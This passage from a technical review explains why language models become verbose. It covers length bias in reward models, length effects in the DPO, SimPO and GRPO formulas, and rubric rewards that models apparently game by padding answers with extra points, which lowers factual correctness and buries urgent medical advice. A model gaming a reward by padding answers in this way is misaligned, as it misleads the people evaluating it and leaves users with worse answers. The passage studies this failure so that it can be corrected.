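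Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal activations. They found a direction associated with length by subtracting the average activations for concise solutions from those for verbose ones, then removed that component whenever the reward model scored an answer. On verbose solutions, the AllenAI model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% with no loss on concise ones, while Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only about two points. The edit also reduced the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. However, the answers the edited AllenAI model picked there lost to its original picks more often than they won, even after correcting for length.

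A strong preference for length no longer seems typical of public reward models, but these tests are weak evidence about the private ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. Even a weak preference could matter, since in the illustration a 50.5% win rate was enough to double the average length.

Large increases in length still happen. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF with GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, roughly doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of difficult chat requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales the reward according to length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on those requests still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra length was therefore unnecessary for the improvement. The paper attributes the increase to length bias in the reward, but GRPO's own formula could also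 have contributed.

A simple length penalty can make a model less accurate and more confident in its answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B using GRPO, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted up to 0.08 points from the reward per token. Average length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with the largest penalty. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The researchers attribute this to the penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models tending to score confident answers higher.

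Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward biases, and none came with enough information about the trained model's other behaviour to rule out this kind of side effect.

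## Length effects in the DPO and GRPO training formulas

A training formula turns labels or rewards into changes in the model's probabilities, and it can treat long and short answers differently even when the labels or rewards do not. Two widely used formulas that do this are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO adds up a quantity over every token of an answer, and GRPO divides by the number of tokens.

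### The DPO loss

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

As before, π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The first term is the implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d:

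loss = −log σ(β × log(π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)) − β × log(π(d | x) / π₀(d | x)))

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

implicit reward = β × Σ log(π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / π₀(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

A longer answer has more terms in this sum. If β is 0.1 and training makes every token of an answer 5% more probable, the implicit reward rises by about 0.49 for a 100-token answer and 1.46 for a 300-token one.

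When the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, training also makes the model more likely to continue at each point before the chosen answer ends, and less likely to produce the rejected answer, including its end token.

### How much longer DPO models wrote

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on two sets of human labels. In Anthropic's conversations, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote about twice as much as the examples, and lower values of β made their answers even longer.

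Within the first tenth of a pass through the conversation data, the model was writing almost twice as much as its starting version. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, but its answers kept getting longer.

On the training answers, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, but on answers that the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of its variation. The labels covered only a limited range of lengths, and beyond that range the model behaved as if longer were better. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a similar effect when the implicit reward was used to pick the better and worse answers for a new training set. The answers picked as better averaged 1,031 characters more than those picked as worse.

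To correct this, Park and colleagues added a length term inside σ:

α × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer)

At the start of training, the two implicit rewards are equal and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the weight falls to 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer.

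The corrected models wrote only slightly more than the starting model. Compared with ordinary DPO models that a high β had kept to the same average length, their win rates were up to about 20 percentage points higher on conversations and 15 on summaries. These results come from one small model and two datasets whose labels slightly favoured longer answers, so they show that training greatly exaggerated this preference, not that the formula alone makes answers longer.

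### Changing only the formula

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same preference pairs with different formulas. Their method, SamPO, randomly picks the same number of tokens from both answers before adding up the implicit rewards. SimPO, another variant, uses averages instead of sums. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

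| Training | Tulu2-13B, mean length (tokens) | Tulu2-13B, win rate | Llama3-8B-Instruct, mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 262 | 10.0% | 421 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 |
| DPO with the length term | 250 | 13.4% | 377 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 |

DPO added 110 tokens to Tulu's average answer, and SamPO added 77. A third version, which averaged the implicit reward over each answer's tokens and then rescaled it, added only 21. All three used the same labels, so the formula must account for some of the difference, although changing the formula can also weaken what the model learns from the labels.

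DPO barely changed the length of Llama's answers, so the sum over tokens doesn't make every model write more. Lu and colleagues think the length stayed nearly the same because Llama had already been through RLHF and DPO.

They also trained Tulu on 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was always shorter. After DPO on these pairs, Tulu scored 6.0 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. It scored 37.9 after DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer was always longer. With SamPO, the scores were 33.9 and 38.0. These scores measure accuracy rather than length, but they show that DPO handled the two kinds of pair very differently.

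The reason is less clear. Lu and colleagues argue that the extra tokens inflate the implicit reward of a longer chosen answer, which gives such pairs more influence. But an inflated reward would make the loss on those pairs smaller, and *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that it was larger. This may be because training often makes even the chosen answer less probable than it was at the start. Each extra token then lowers the implicit reward, which raises the loss and makes training change the model more in response to that pair. Both papers conclude that pairs with longer chosen answers have too much influence.

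### SimPO's division by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the starting model from the formula and divide by length:

reward = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss also requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

A formula that leaves out the starting model must divide each answer's total log-probability by its length. Without that division, if the logarithm of each token's probability averages −1, a 300-token chosen answer totals −300 and a 200-token rejected answer totals −200. To rank the chosen answer higher, training would have to make long text much more probable. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive text and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

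The SimPO paper also measured the correlation between an answer's length and the average log probability of its tokens. It was 0.82 for SimPO without dividing by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. DPO falls in between because its comparison with the starting model cancels part of the length effect.

These correlations poorly predict how much a model writes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. The preference pairs in that experiment were the model's own answers, ranked by another model.

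Dividing by length can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's conversations, the SimPO model's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. In one case it wrote only "Sure!" where the preferred example was "I'll give you the links." GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. In the same test, the length term from Park and colleagues cut the average only from 250 tokens to 246. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the same term shortened answers by only about 6% over repeated rounds of DPO.

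Researchers disagree about how much the training formula contributes to verbosity. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO "inherently length-normalized", but its experiments use a version that divides by length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes verbosity to chosen answers that are systematically longer. The labels also affect length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more than one trained on labels that simply favoured the larger model's answer.

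*AdaDPO* (2026) changed how DPO balances its updates. In 14 of 16 settings, it found less sign that models were winning through length. The evidence is consistent with the DPO formula exaggerating length differences in the labels, by an amount that depends on the data and the starting model.

### GRPO's division by length

GRPO needs a reward for each answer instead of preference pairs. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is

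Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a math question, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update, it maximises

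(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) × Σₜ Aᵢ × π(yᵢ,ₜ) / π_old(yᵢ,ₜ)

where G is the number of answers in the group, yᵢ,ₜ is token t of answer i, and π_old is the version of the policy that wrote the answers.

Because of the 1/|yᵢ| factor, each token in a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets a penalty of 1/200, or 0.005, while each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets 0.0005. The end token is one of those tokens, so training discourages stopping after 200 tokens ten times as strongly as stopping after 2,000.

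For correct answers the effect reverses, and each token of a short answer gets a larger boost than each token of a long one. The net effect on length should depend on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard questions therefore push length up until the model can solve most of them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a related training method, which produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than with correct ones alone.

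The question drew attention because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote increasingly long responses during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the division by length could be partly responsible. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

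Their correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and standard deviation. Every token of a wrong answer then gets the same penalty, however long the answer is. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both formulas. Length rose with reward at first under both, so the divisions can't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, outputs kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy.

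Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions at once, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by the standard deviation could matter too. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but a reward model gives the longest one 0.01 points more than the others. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the gap were a full point. A very weak preference for length could therefore have a strong effect when the answers' scores are otherwise similar.

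### Later findings on GRPO

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider GRPO's length bias "not very significant", because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a larger effect in GSPO, a successor that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each formula and kept everything else the same, its outputs grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

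They explain that GSPO's limit discards more wrong answers than correct ones, so the correct answers dominate, and the division by length favours the short ones. However, adding harder mathematics problems to the training questions made outputs longer under GSPO.

By contrast, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO's division, which fits the predicted bias. But removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, makes training updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

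### Penalties for overlong answers

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each answer's own length. If a group's answers total 8,000 tokens, every token of a wrong answer with advantage −1 has a penalty of 1/8,000, whether that answer is long or short. DAPO also subtracts points from answers that come close to the output cap. Liu, Yin and colleagues use a penalty of this kind:

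penalty = min(0, 0.3 × (L_max − L_buffer − |y|) / L_buffer)

For their text models, the cap L_max is 32,768 tokens and L_buffer is 4,096. Answers of up to 28,672 tokens lose no points, an answer of 30,720 tokens loses 0.15, and one that reaches the cap loses 0.3. A correct answer earns 1 point, so even at the cap it scores higher than a short wrong one in the same format. This penalty can discourage runaway generation, but it would never affect a 300-word answer about penicillin.

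In Lamparth and colleagues' chat-model experiment, a penalty on every token shortened ordinary answers, but trivia accuracy fell. The model's stated confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. The chance that it stated more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

The DPO and SimPO experiments measured the length of answers that a user would see, as did Lamparth and colleagues. The GRPO experiments on mathematics and science questions measured the combined length of the reasoning and the final answer. The final answer is often a single number or expression, so nearly all the extra length was in the reasoning, which many chatbots hide.

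GRPO divides the penalty for a poor output by the length of the whole output, including any reasoning, so it should affect the length of visible answers less when the model reasons first. If a model answers directly, lengthening a poor answer from 100 to 300 tokens cuts its penalty per token by two thirds. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning come first, the same change cuts it by only about 9%.

Chat training also differs from mathematics training because its rewards usually come from a reward model, so an answer counts as bad if it scores below its group's average, even if nothing in it is wrong. Every group whose scores differ contains answers above and below the average, so the pressures towards short good answers and long bad ones may partly cancel. None of these studies compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on ordinary chat requests, so it remains unknown how much the division by length contributes to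 the verbosity users see.

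## Rewards that count covered points

Developers increasingly use a rubric reward for open-ended requests such as "My baby has a fever", because a program can't check the reply as it can the final answer to a mathematics problem. Each training prompt comes with a checklist of criteria, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one.

A rubric lets a developer see which points an answer missed, whereas a reward model returns a single unexplained number. But training on rubrics can make answers much longer, even though none of the criteria has to mention length. In two recent medical experiments, models trained this way ended up writing about four times as much as before, a larger increase than in the RLHF and DPO experiments above.

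### From a checklist to a number

The usual reward is a weighted sum. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ × s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is one criterion for prompt x, wₖ is its weight, and s is the judge's score for answer y on that criterion, usually 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts the reward between 0 and 1.

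With yes-or-no scores, the standard rubric reward is the share of the checklist, by weight, that the answer covers. Search engine researchers call this kind of measure recall, meaning how much of what should be included is there. The reward has no term for recall's counterpart, precision, which is the share of the answer's content that belongs there.

Suppose the checklist for "Who discovered penicillin?" has five criteria, with invented weights that add up to 10.

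| Criterion | Weight | "Alexander Fleming" | Three sentences | Twelve sentences, one of them false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Alexander Fleming | 5 | met | met | met |
| Gives the year, 1928 | 2 | not met | met | met |
| Mentions the contaminated dish | 1 | not met | met | met |
| Credits the Oxford team | 1 | not met | met | met |
| Makes no false statement | 1 | met | met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

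The two-word answer contains everything the user asked for and gets the lowest reward. The twelve-sentence answer scores 0.3 higher even though it includes a false statement. If all twelve sentences were true, it would score 1.0, the same as the three-sentence answer, so the reward does not penalize the nine extra sentences.

Extra text rarely loses points. It seldom undoes a criterion the answer has already met, so the main risk is breaking one that forbids something. Suppose a paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting a two-point criterion and a 10% chance of breaking the one-point ban on false statements. On average, it gains 0.4 points and loses 0.1. A model that can't see the checklist therefore does best by covering anything that might be on it.

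### What the criteria ask for

Real checklists mostly list things an answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which concern faults such as false claims or forbidden content, carried 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified.

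The imbalance was smaller (76.1% to 22.5%) in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written checklists. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list the facts an answer should include in a rubric than to list every way the answer could mislead or ramble.

The checklists in their training data came from RubricHub, a dataset in which language models derive criteria from reference answers. This could carry one model's verbosity over to another. If a reference answer to the penicillin question covers the Oxford team, mentioning the team can become a criterion that earns the new model points.

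The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they were not.

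Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

These judges preferred the less complete answer, although AI judges comparing two answers often favour the more complete one. Rating conciseness separately may have made them pay more attention to length than they otherwise would.

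The extra text may be part of the reason factual correctness fell. As training went on, answers contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims would contain an error 18% of the time and an answer with 40 claims 55% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

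Over the medical training run, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is consistent with the imbalance in the checklists causing the extra text. But Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational, since they never changed the balance of criteria. They also trained only one model per setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

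### Judges that accept a mention

A weak judge makes it even easier to get credit for covering a point. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its verdicts on criteria that the model had only just started to meet. In medicine, the share of these verdicts that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

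In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. A model trained with such a judge can gain points by briefly mentioning many subjects, much as vague answers gained points from the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

A better judge reduced the loss in quality but didn't eliminate it. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lost 2.26 points in overall quality, compared with 0.95 for the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B (this comparison covers all the runs, so its figure differs slightly from the table's). The science models lost 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in science, the model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting version when judges had no rubric.

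### Rewarding precision as well

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran the kind of experiment that was needed after Mahmoud and colleagues' results. They used the same starting model and number of medical prompts from RubricHub, but changed the reward. Their reward, FORK, scores precision as well as recall.

To measure precision, a grading model splits the answer into sentences, discards greetings, headings and similar material, and matches the remaining sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if four sentences address the same criterion, each gets a quarter. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold the grader sets for each answer. The grader also checks whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

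FORK combines the two measures in a weighted harmonic mean:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall. (This β is not the one in the KL penalty.) With β = 1, "Alexander Fleming" has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 1, for a reward of 0.75. The twelve-sentence answer has a recall of 0.9, but if only three of its sentences are both necessary and correct, its precision is 0.25 and its reward falls to 0.39. The three-sentence answer still gets 1.0.

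For medical prompts, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Standard, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
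| Standard, with more weight on absence | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The standard reward made answers 3.8 times as long, and almost three quarters of their sentences were unnecessary, incorrect or both. Answers reached 9,195 characters, which is roughly the 2,000 tokens of context used in training, so they might have grown longer with a larger context. When the reward included precision, answers were 45% longer than the starting model's. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the earlier correlations, because changing the reward removed most of the extra length.

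The paper's abstract reports that the win rate improved from 10.6% to 68.0% and attributes the lower figure to the original recall-based reward. In the full results, 10.6% is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with a reference model's. The original reward's win rate was 3.1%, so the improvement over it is larger than the abstract reports.

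With β set to 1, FORK's recall was 3.2 percentage points lower than the standard reward's. At β = 1.25, its recall matched the standard reward's 35.8%, precision stayed high at 49.0%, and answers were still less than half as long. The standard reward lengthened answers less on science prompts, from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, and with FORK they were 3,038 characters long. But on ResearchQA, a separate benchmark of research questions, FORK's recall was 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for the standard reward.

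Smaller changes to the checklist barely helped. The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but answers still averaged 8,457 characters. In a rubric with 26 other criteria of equal weight, a ban on padding would be worth less than 4% of the reward, and a model could recover that by covering one more point. Giving absence-based criteria more weight didn't shorten answers much either. This suggests that reweighting alone isn't enough, although an AI model chose the new weights, and larger ones might have worked better.

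In a sample of 40 answers the model wrote before this training, FORK's method already classed 51% of the sentences as unnecessary. The researchers could delete about 40% of the sentences, starting with the least necessary, with almost no loss of recall.

The win rates are less reliable than the lengths, because how heavily a judge penalizes an overlong answer evidently depends a great deal on the judging instructions. Ryu and colleagues also tested a version of FORK with precision criteria written separately for each prompt, and its answers averaged 6,748 characters. This version won only 20.7% of comparisons under the main judging instructions but 88.6% under instructions taken from another paper, slightly more than the 84.8% that FORK with β = 1 won under the same instructions.

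FORK also uses the rubric to define which text is necessary. If the checklist includes the contaminated dish, a sentence about the dish counts as necessary even if the user didn't want it. The method can remove text that earns no points, but it can't identify criteria that don't belong on the checklist.

### Adding points up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a different part of the reward is at fault, the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing hard points by covering easy ones. Deciding whether a baby with a fever needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning, while a reminder to give fluids takes almost none. If both add the same amount to the score, a model can miss the decision and make up the loss with reminders.

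Before training anything, the researchers tested this by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the standard reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3). Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion covered raised the reward by 22.7 points.

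Next they trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and had an AI judge score its HealthBench answers for coverage of the example-specific checklists and for what they call appropriateness. Physicians had agreed on the appropriateness criteria, which played no part in training. A typical criterion is that an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

Training with the standard reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be lost in a wordy answer.

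The researchers then trained further models, changing one part of the set-up at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
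| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. ProRubric, the method the paper proposes, has a language model rewrite the checklist as two to five broader requirements. Each requirement ends with a failure clause that cancels its credit, for example if the answer delays urgent care.

A group counts only if the answer meets everything in it. If the criteria are independent, the value of working on one of them depends on the others:

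gain from raising pᵢ = (group's share of the total weight) × (product of the other criteria's probabilities)

Here pᵢ is the probability of meeting criterion i. Under a weighted sum, meeting one criterion in a group of five with equal weights always adds one fifth of the group's weight to the reward. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it adds an average of only about 6% of the group's weight if the model meets each of the other four half the time, but about 66% if it meets each of them 90% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring therefore gives little reward for isolated mentions and much more for completing a nearly finished group.

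An all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. Giving partial credit for each of ProRubric's broader requirements worked about as well (36.3), and so did asking the judge for one overall score for the whole checklist. None of these versions adds up separate scores for each small criterion.

The damage also varied by subject. Under the standard reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing. Science criteria often require a derivation, so naming an item usually earned nothing. Regrouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss in science.

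### Precision or addition?

FORK and ProRubric both start from the observation that rewarding a model for covering separate points encourages it to keep adding material. Both studies also found that changing the weights of the criteria did not fix this. Ryu and colleagues argue that the reward lacks a penalty for unnecessary or incorrect text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues instead that easy points should not be able to replace important ones, and treats length as a symptom.

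In the penicillin example, suppose a developer puts "names Fleming" and "makes no false statement" in one all-or-nothing group, worth 6 points, and the three historical details in another, worth 4. The twelve-sentence answer with a false statement drops from 0.9 to 0.4, below the two-word answer's 0.6. But if all twelve sentences are true, the long answer still gets 1.0. FORK gives it only 0.4, because nine of its sentences address no criterion.

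The training results show the same difference. ProRubric's answers to medical questions still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the starting model. A high score on one of its requirements can make up for a low score on another, and extra material can earn points on each. FORK's answers stayed within about 50% of the starting model's length, even though FORK kept the weighted sum inside its recall term. So adding up points does not by itself make a model write at great length, at least when unnecessary sentences are penalized.

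The test with shorter answers is less decisive than it looks. Rubric training had made answers about four times as long, so cutting them by 42% left them still more than twice as long as the starting model's. The researchers shortened the answers by halving the maximum response length, which limits length but doesn't reward keeping the important sentences. The result shows that a tighter limit doesn't restore good judgement, but leaves open whether answers would remain inappropriate if the reward discouraged each unnecessary sentence.

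A result from Ryu and colleagues also supports the case against adding up criteria. For their "overall preference" reward, a judge instead chose the better of two answers, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. This reward kept answers almost as short as FORK did, though recall was lower. However, the judge's instructions mentioned necessity, so the reward stopped adding up criteria and began accounting for necessity at the same time.

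Neither study tested the other's method, and they measured success differently. Ryu and colleagues counted wins against the starting model, while the ProRubric researchers used physicians' criteria. On present evidence, rewarding coverage without penalizing unnecessary text better explains why answers are long. Adding up separate points helps explain why a longer answer can omit or bury what matters most.

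A third approach makes the checklist less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, using the same subset for every answer to a prompt. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and scored them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge than the one used in training. Late in training, models trained with dropout scored up to 3 points higher on the medical benchmark and up to 7 points higher on the science one than models trained without it. Their scores still fell from their peak, but by less. According to the researchers' analysis, dropout changes only the scale of each answer's average advantage, so a model still gains from covering more points.

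### Correcting HealthBench for length

Rubrics also create a problem when developers use them to compare finished models. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that longer answers have "more opportunities to satisfy positive rubric criteria" and can raise scores without being more useful. It began adjusting HealthBench scores for length:

adjusted score = score − penalty × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is measured in characters, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The penalty is 2.99 points on the main benchmark, 3.92 on a harder subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. OpenAI estimated the penalties by running its own models at different verbosity settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same formula.

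| Model | Mean length (characters) | HealthBench, unadjusted | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score and the lowest adjusted one. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote less than half as much, moves from fifth place to first after the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI now considers more informative, Astra leads both before the adjustment (68.2) and after it (64.7). Rubric scores can keep improving without longer answers. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the unadjusted Professional score rose by 4.1 points while the average answer shrank from 3,228 to 3,185 characters. The figures don't explain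 why OpenAI's answers became shorter.

The same correction affects results for other developers' models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) gives length-adjusted Professional scores of 59.08 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57.76 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 43.10 for KMed-31B, a medical model, all with reasoning switched off. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,400 characters, and the correction lowered its score by roughly 7 points.

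Whether a model's score improves can depend on the size of the length penalty. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical fine-tuning raised the HealthBench score of the open model Apertus-70B by 10.0 points but lengthened its average answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. *MeditronFO* then applied a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, OpenAI's figure for HealthBench Professional, which reduced the gain to 4.6 points. OpenAI's figure for the main benchmark is 2.99, which would subtract almost 11 points for the extra length and erase the gain. It isn't clear which penalty is right here, because *MeditronFO* used a different grading model from OpenAI's.

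Adjusting scores for length doesn't always change how models rank. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated the effect of length by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers, then adjusted the scores of ten models. The ranking stayed the same on real-world cases and changed only slightly on standardised ones.

According to the paper, asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. A penalty estimated this way therefore includes the benefit of useful information, as the length term in AlpacaEval's correction does. The penalty is the same for 500 characters about when to call an ambulance as for 500 characters of repetition.

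Used as a training reward, an adjustment of this size would still leave room for padding. In a rubric with 26 equally weighted criteria, meeting one more adds about 3.8 points. With a penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters, a model could add up to about 640 characters, or roughly 100 words, to meet that criterion before the penalty cancelled the gain.

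## How sampling rules can keep a list going

Training sets the probability of each possible next token, but the rule the software uses to pick one can turn a list of 25 items into one that never ends.

### One list under several rules

Suppose a model is writing a list and, after each item, gives a 96% probability to starting another item and 4% to the end token. In a real model, these two numbers would change as the list grew, and thousands of other tokens would share a little of the probability. Fixed numbers make the sampling rules easier to compare.

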